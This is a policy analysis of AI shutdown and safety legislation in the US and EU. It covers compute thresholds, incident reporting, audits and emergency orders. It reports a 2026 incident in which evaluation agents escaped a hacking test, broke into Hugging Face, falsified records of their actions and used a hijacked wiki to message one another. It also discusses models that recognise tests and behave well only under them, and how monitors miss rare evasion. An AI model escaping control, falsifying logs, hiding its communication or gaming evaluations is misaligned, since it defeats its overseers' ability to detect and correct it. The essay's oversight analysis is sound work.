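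The draft also exempts technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This is reasonable for a faulty log file, but read literally, the exemption also covers an off switch that fails during an emergency, if the company repairs it in that time.

The duty applies only to a "covered entity", which must meet all of these conditions:

- It operates a "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
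- It offers that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from that technology in the previous calendar year.

If "that technology" in the revenue test means one particular model, a model released in January would not bring its developer under the rules until the following January, because it earned nothing in the previous year. By then, a newer model may already have replaced it. The sponsors presumably mean a company's whole line of models, but the text does not establish this. On either reading, a laboratory that builds a very powerful system and sells nothing is exempt. A developer that only publishes model weights for download is probably exempt too, since it hosts no service, although CISA would have to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions.

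The compute test is also imprecise. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) describes the $100 million as the cost of training the system, but the draft refers to the computing power used in *developing* it, which could include failed runs and experiments. Those can be a large part of the total, so a developer near the threshold would have good reason to argue for excluding them.

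### Whether the July incident would count

A "covered incident" starts a 15-day deadline for reporting to the department and opens the way to an emergency order. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
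- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The examples given of a loss-of-control scenario include subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, altering safety restrictions without permission, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights. The list is not exhaustive and no minimum harm applies, so the definition could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test to appear successful, since that agent is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The definition also depends on the system's goal, which is as hard to prove as a person's motive.

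The facts of the July incident fit two of the four kinds. The agents pursued a goal OpenAI had not intended, and some learned to falsify records of their actions. The clause on interfering with a shutdown instruction probably does not apply, because nobody is known to have ordered the attacking agents to stop during the attack. The published accounts report no deaths and no damage near $100 million.

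All four kinds must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. This exclusion is a difficulty because the agents escaped while OpenAI was running a structured test of its models' hacking ability. Broadband Breakfast draws attention to both facts.

A government lawyer could reply that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's production servers were not part of one. But the draft does not define "other structured testing" or attach that condition to it, so OpenAI could answer that the whole episode was a test until its staff stopped the evaluations. The dispute is over whether "outside" refers to where the conduct happened or to why the developer was running the model.

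Most of the agents were also copies of a model that OpenAI had not released. It is unclear whether the draft bill covers unreleased models, though Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems offered to third parties. A covered *company* must offer a system to others, but a covered *technology* only has to meet the cost test. OpenAI might therefore qualify as a company through its public models and then owe duties for every system that meets the cost test, released or not. A developer facing a penalty would argue instead that the phrase "such technology" ties every duty to the product on sale, and a court might agree.

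The timing explains some of this, because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization Review, 2026), although the sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill. Excluding tests makes sense if they stay contained, because developers should not have to fear an official report whenever they discover a fault. A short amendment could keep the exclusion but end it whenever a system affects computers or people outside the test.

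### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. All developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, uses much of the same language but drops the injury requirement, so developers would have to report a model's escape even if it harmed nobody, which that part of the California law does not require.

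SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls. Its testing exemption for this behaviour is better drafted than the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, because it applies only to evaluations designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's July tests were meant to elicit hacking, not the falsification of OpenAI's own records, so the exemption would probably not protect the company. The state would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased and that the models were above the compute threshold.

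New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same general design. It also covers models starting at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires a developer to prove that it can switch a model off. A regulator's case would depend on whether the company published a framework, followed it, and made the required reports.

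The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The provider can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks they must address and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

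The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is close to the subject of the AI Kill Switch Act, but the Code imposes a different duty. A company that signs it promises to assess the risk, decide in advance how much is acceptable, and stay within that limit. A regulator must then show that the assessment was poor or that the company ignored it, which is harder to prove than a broken switch. However, the Code's approach can catch a model that is likely to resist shutdown before anyone needs to stop it.

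### Models that stay inside the company

Many of these rules take effect when a developer offers a model to the public. But developers use their strongest models internally first, and most of the agents in the July incident ran on an unreleased model. A developer could in principle keep such a model in-house indefinitely and use it to speed up its own research, gaining much of the commercial advantage described earlier without triggering any duty that depends on a release.

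| Law or bill | Which models it covers | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Over $100 million in compute, from a company with $500 million in revenue from the technology | Unclear |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Testing duty can apply once training starts; the ban on deployment covers only outside release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Covered, with regular risk summaries from large developers |
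| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Superintelligence, or any system with one precursor trait | Covered |
| SB 53 (California law) | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Covered, with regular risk summaries from large developers |
| AI Act (EU law) | Presumed over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or designated | Research and development before market release mostly exempt |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed provisions. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer would send the Department of Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. Incident reports would have to state whether the incident involved internal use. Licensed outside assessors would examine the largest developers' internal use as well as their public releases. SB 53 already requires similar summaries but not licensed assessors.

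The EU's exemption is limited, because the Code of Practice applies during development to a provider that intends to sell a model, requiring it to assess the model's risks before release. But a model that never goes on sale can fall outside these rules, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The July incident only partly fits this exclusion, because some of the agents ran on a public model.

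The drafters of these exemptions took into account that covering internal models would slow harmless research. Developers train many experimental models and discard most of them, and each would need a full safety assessment. A rule could instead apply once a developer gives an internal model a network connection, lets it run as an agent for long periods, or uses it to write code for later models. Those are the conditions under which an unreleased model could do damage, and company records would normally show when they began.

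### How quickly a compute threshold decays

American lawmakers have mostly settled on 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that figure means less every year. Suppose that a certain level of ability takes *C* FLOP to reach today, and that better algorithms divide the requirement by *k* each year. After *t* years the same ability takes

*C* / *k*<sup>*t*</sup>.

The requirement has fallen tenfold when *k*<sup>*t*</sup> = 10, which happens after

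*t* = ln 10 / ln *k* years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put *k* at about six, with wide uncertainty. They combined many benchmarks into a single scale of ability so they could compare models from different years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a *k* of about three, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

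| Yearly gain in efficiency (*k*) | Time for a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP ability to need only 10<sup>25</sup> | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

At the sixfold rate, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when the Senate received S. 2938 in September 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> by early December 2026. The bill would have lost most of its reach in 14 months, even if its text stayed the same. The calculation treats *k* as constant and equal for all abilities, which it surely is not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that automating AI research could make progress even faster.

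A threshold in dollars also weakens as computing gets cheaper. The same paper estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. If cloud prices follow, the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls by a factor of 6 × 1.3, or 7.8, each year, so a $100 million system costs about $13 million to reproduce a year later. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, $100 million, the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold, buys roughly 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That figure rises as computing gets cheaper, even as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model.

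On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In many cases they used "considerably less", according to a quotation from the article in a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). According to the same post, Anthropic clarified that the totals include the later stages of training. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count those stages too, so the models are still below the threshold when they are included.

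Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very strongest models to have used more. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but it has to report only incidents involving models above that threshold. If a highly capable model below the threshold escaped its controls, the developer would not have to report it.

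That may already have happened. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also acknowledged that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so his statement is weak evidence about how much compute OpenAI's models used. The question is hard to settle from outside because the leading laboratories usually keep their compute totals secret.

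### Compute as a first filter

There is still a good case for compute thresholds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls training compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities. A developer can estimate the total compute before training begins, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. A threshold also exempts small companies and most university laboratories from rules written for a few very large companies. Compute doesn't have to measure danger precisely, so long as the law uses it to choose which models to test and not to decide which are safe.

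The filter should err on the low side, because a developer whose harmless model is caught only pays for some unnecessary tests, while nobody outside the company may look at a dangerous model that is missed. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for large developers, 凤凰网 reports, and McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect his company more than most because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. A company deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would restrict it more than its rivals, though at sixfold annual progress, a single tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of that progress.

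Lowering the compute threshold covers many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed threshold covers a growing number of models even as efficient ones fall below it. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

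The FRONTIER Act seems designed to guard only against covering too many models. Officials would have to review the threshold at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, but they could only raise it. If efficiency gains put dangerous models below the threshold, they could only ask Congress for a new law. S. 2938 allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a new definition, which takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. The AI Kill Switch Act is more flexible, since CISA would update its definitions every year and could broaden or narrow them. The EU's power to designate individual models provides similar flexibility.

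Another remedy is to set criteria for companies as well as models. There are far fewer leading developers than large models, and a company's total spending on AI is harder to disguise than the size of one training run. The FRONTIER Act already has a spending test. It counts a developer as "large" if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million, but the company must also have trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If either condition were enough, a company that met the spending test could not avoid the rules by training its models more efficiently.

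In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss is a closer measure of ability than compute, so a limit on it would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stop the first stage just short of the limit and add the most dangerous abilities afterwards.

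## How regulators find out what happens inside a company

To enforce a limit on compute or pretraining loss, a regulator needs figures that usually only the developer has. Most other rules for AI models have the same problem. The regulator can get this information through five channels, and the developer has some influence over each.

| Channel | What reaches the regulator | Who controls it | How a firm could shade it |
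|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The developer's account of an event | The developer, which decides whether the event counts | Read the definition narrowly, or avoid looking |
| Document demands | Company records and written answers | The regulator picks the questions, the developer writes the answers | Answer literally, or keep fewer records |
| Outside evaluation | Test results and the evaluators' judgement | Whoever grants access and sets the scope | Limit the time, narrow the scope, redact the findings |
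| Audits | An opinion on whether the company's controls work | Whoever hires the auditor | Pick a lenient auditor |
| Whistleblowers | Emails and first-hand accounts | The employee | Restrict who knows, or threaten those who talk |

Several weak channels can add up to good detection if they fail independently. If each of the five has a 20% chance of exposing a given breach, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. But the first four rely largely on records the company keeps. If one doctored log defeats all four, they amount to a single channel, and the chance that either they or a whistleblower exposes the breach is only 1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or 36%. The penalty needed to deter the breach then nearly doubles, because the company is only about half as likely to be caught.

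### Incident reports

In July 2025 only the EU and China required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Under the EU's AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Commission has published a reporting form and says that filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal.

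The Act defines a serious incident by its results. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, quotes the definition as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

This leaves a gap for shutdown evasion. If an agent disables its off switch and engineers stop it an hour later by cutting the power, it has probably caused none of these harms, so the company need not report it. The AI Office might hear of the behaviour only after it had hurt someone. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

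American state laws have a similar gap. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The institute considers it far from clear that the Hugging Face break-in met the definition.

*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank cep, points out that the EU's exemption for research before release may also exclude internal tests such as July's from these rules. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

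OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but independent security researchers revealed another incident. In September 2026 they disclosed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report. The researchers wrote that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. If OpenAI is right, it may have had nothing to report, but the company responsible for reporting incidents was also the main source on what had happened.

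In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, and Reuters found that the company's leadership had known for weeks. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission said that the company had reported it, but declined to say when. Both accounts can be true if the report came late. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay".

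Requiring a company to report what it knows also gives it a reason to avoid finding out more. Days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own records, the law firm Faegre Drinker reports. By the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. A company that never ran such a search would have less to report, and a regulator would struggle to show that it had broken a reporting rule. The words "keep track of" in the EU's Act give the AI Office grounds to ask what a company did to look for such cases.

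### Demands for documents

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to require developers to provide information. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the office's powers as a sequence. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance records. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and then order changes under Article 93. A provider that ignores a demand, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine.

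The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogues are not sufficient. Dialogues are quicker and may draw out more from a cooperative company. But the fine for a misleading answer applies to formal demands, so a company that wants to mislead runs less risk in a dialogue.

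The first formal demands went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that does not answer gets a second request and can then face a fine.

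Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the security questions, but said the Commission had left some out because it was already in close dialogue with them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

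Officials can spot a missing document only if they know that it should exist. A company can answer each question literally, send thousands of pages, or move sensitive discussions from email to meetings. It can also attract less scrutiny by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission has said that it will place more trust in companies that sign, and that others can expect more requests for information. This policy makes sense for an office short of staff, but it gives a developer that plans to cheat an extra reason to sign.

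The office is short of staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit group, says in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that only about 35 people work on enforcement. The Commission reported 145 staff in total, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. It has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The office has more than 30 companies to question, so Touzet's estimate works out to about one enforcement official per company. By comparison, METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in took three people six days, and they needed an AI model to read the transcripts.

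Touzet therefore wants the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. According to Christoph, the research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models is even smaller.

### Outside evaluation

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office go beyond requesting documents. The office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. It can also act if the Act's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk. The AI Office chooses the evaluator and the questions, but the developer still supplies the model and could supply a better-behaved version than the one it uses.

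The enforcement steps reported between August and October were requests for information, so the best evidence of what outsiders can find comes from reviews that developers agreed to. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

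METR also found that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated this acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, citing its expectations for future models. Whether or not METR prompted that statement, outsiders with good access had corrected a developer's published account within about three months.

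The public can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the evidence could speed up other developers. That is plausible, especially given METR's finding about the pace of progress, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. Officials bound to secrecy could read the full version without helping a competitor, which is a strong argument for giving a regulator access that the public does not get.

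In October 2026 METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, after two researchers with deep access tested it for three weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for letting these reviewers in. A developer with worse practices can decline, so voluntary reviews probably make the industry look better than it is.

### Passing the test and misbehaving afterwards

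Tests are useful to a regulator only if the product behaves the same way in use. For years, beginning with 2009 models sold in the United States, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The cars ran their full pollution controls only during these tests.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that lowered their emissions during official laboratory tests, so more of those tests would not have exposed it. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In their report of May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the US standard for nitrogen oxides by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted to the software after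 regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015 covered about 482,000 cars and put their emissions at up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen then acknowledged that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software.

An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. Current models are much more capable and can probably do better. A model that can recognise a test could behave differently during it, though it won't necessarily do so.

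Let *q* be the share of real tasks on which a model would evade shutdown, and *r* the chance that it recognises a test and behaves well for that reason. In *n* separate tests, the chance of seeing any evasion is

1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *r*))<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *q* = 1% and 300 tests, a model that never recognises a test has a 95% chance of being caught. That chance falls to 26% if the model recognises 90% of tests, and to 3% if it recognises 99%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes the tests are independent. If all the tests share a feature that shows they are tests, such as an obviously invented company, running more of them does not help.

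A developer could deliberately make a model behave well only under test by training it on the regulator's tests. Investigators of Volkswagen could examine software instructions that somebody had written. The weights of a neural network contain no such instructions, so an inspector who found this behavior would not know whether the developer had cheated. Proof would have to come from training records or staff. A rule could avoid the question of intent by making the developer responsible for how its model behaves in use, whatever the tests found.

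The AI equivalent of driving the car on the road is monitoring real use. Küsters, an expert cep quotes, warns that raising an alarm in live operation is different from spotting bad behaviour afterwards in one known case, because bad behaviour is rare in live operation. If one run in 10,000 involves an attempt to evade shutdown, and a monitor catches 99% of these attempts but wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, a million runs would produce 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Staff who find a real problem behind only one alarm in a hundred may well stop checking carefully.

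### The White House Accord

The US federal government has no general power like the AI Office's to demand records from AI developers. It relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

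- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

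The Accord set no dates, but the White House announced some after a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. It has to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording for the board committee is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by that January date to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

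A company that misses these dates faces no penalty, although Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). No one enforces the Accord either. The task force can hold meetings and ask for dates, but the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to send them to the government. Basu describes part of the terms as "police yourselves", and Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

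Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories defended the Accord at a press briefing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start" and said it would not be the last step. Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety and described the developers as "moving together as one". Trump argued that models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them. He praised the companies' self-policing and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors.

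The case for the Accord is stronger than most of this criticism suggests. Nobody has yet settled what a competent audit of a frontier model includes, so a statute written now could require the wrong method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Hiring an auditor within three months of signing would also be fast, given that Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation. Some of the promises will be easy to check, including the one to hire an auditor by January.

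Trump's point about complexity is weaker, because a model too complex for a government inspector to assess will also be too complex for a hired auditor. The agencies he named mostly pursue wrongdoers after a breach, and they would first need to learn that it had happened.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan measured how this arrangement can affect auditors' honesty in another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports their two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

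The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team remeasured some of the chimneys to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is fine dust and soot. The checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if the auditors had chosen numbers to meet it. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked in both groups were more truthful in the reformed one, so the improvement cannot be due only to replacing dishonest auditors.

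If auditors report 7 violators where there are 59, they catch at most about one in eight. By the earlier condition for deterrence, the penalty would then have to be more than eight times the gain from polluting, even if every reported violation were punished.

Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk of punishment, since Gujarat's regulator could close a plant for extreme violations. Honest auditors at AI companies would have less effect under the Accord, because nobody can penalize a company based on their findings.

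A similar scheme for AI would charge developers a levy and use it to pay auditors a fixed fee. A public body would assign the auditors and repeat some of their work, and the auditors would report to that body as well as to the developer's board. The EU already has part of this in Article 92, under which the AI Office appoints the experts. The trial changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most, and a government that copied only the random assignment might see much less benefit.

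The comparison has limits. Gujarat's auditors measured a physical quantity against a fixed limit, so a second team could show that a reading was false. Two honest evaluators can get different results from the same AI model if they word their instructions differently, as the shutdown experiments showed. Six companies are also too few for a regulator to notice suspicious clustering in their results. And because so few evaluators are qualified, many of those available will have worked for a developer or hope to.

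Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as fees. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer to grant it access next time, and METR's staff have acknowledged worrying about this when they drafted their findings. Changing who pays evaluators does not remove that worry, but a legal right of access does, and the EU provides one for evaluators appointed by the AI Office.

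### Whistleblowers

Employees are the only source that can expose a false record, because they may know what happened before anyone edited it. The dismissed safety warnings at OpenAI became public this way. According to Duball, The New York Times saw company emails, so the evidence reached a newspaper rather than a regulator. The AI Office has its own whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler.

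Developers can deter staff from speaking out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. California's SB 53 now forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who saw the same evidence would have to rely on general employment law. Americans can also use the EU's reporting tool, but the EU can do little for them if a company in San Francisco fires them.

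A developer can also limit how many people know about a violation. Running a large training project in secret takes many engineers, but suppressing one bad test result may take only two or three people, all of whom may own shares. To address a similar problem in finance, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Under the Accord, there would be no fines from which to pay such a reward. Even under a law with large fines, the reward might be less than an early employee of a trillion-dollar company stands to lose if the disclosure keeps the company's next model off the market.

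## Shutdown orders, penalties and their legal limits

A regulator that finds out about a dangerous model has to stop it and, if the company broke a rule, make sure the company ends up worse off than if it had complied. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government a procedure for both. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026.

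### An emergency order, step by step

Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft of 13 July, an emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency CISA, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The department orders the company to act in proportion to the incident. The order can be as mild as suspending one account or as severe as shutting the model down.
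3. The company preserves the model's weights and telemetry, which is the automatic record of what the system did.
4. As far as practicable, the company tells operators and users about the order and how it may affect them.
5. The company confirms to the department that it has carried out the order.
6. The department checks this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It also reports to Congress.
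7. Within 48 hours of the order, the company can petition the department to reconsider, but it has to keep obeying in the meantime. The department has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
8. Within 60 days of the order, the company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it.

The department can issue an order only after an incident. If testers warn that a model will probably escape next week, officials can't use the emergency power to stop it. They can rely only on their standing rules, which may require companies to have milder measures ready for a credible risk.

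The department also has to hear about the incident in time. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had 15 days to report this, so it could have waited until 4 August, and by then it had shut down every version it knew of. The department could have learned of the attack earlier, when Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but would not have known which company to send the order to.

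A mistaken order could be very expensive. The petition goes to the same department that issued the order, which may not answer until the seventh day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), or about $185 million a day, so switching off all its models for a week would put about $1.3 billion at risk. The court could suspend the order sooner under its ordinary powers, but the draft sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order.

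The audit is the step most likely to catch a company that cheats. Anyone can see whether a public service has gone offline, but a developer could turn it off, confirm the shutdown, and keep using the model for its own research. Inspectors would need to get the data centre's records of its chips' jobs before anyone could edit them.

### Copies that an order cannot reach

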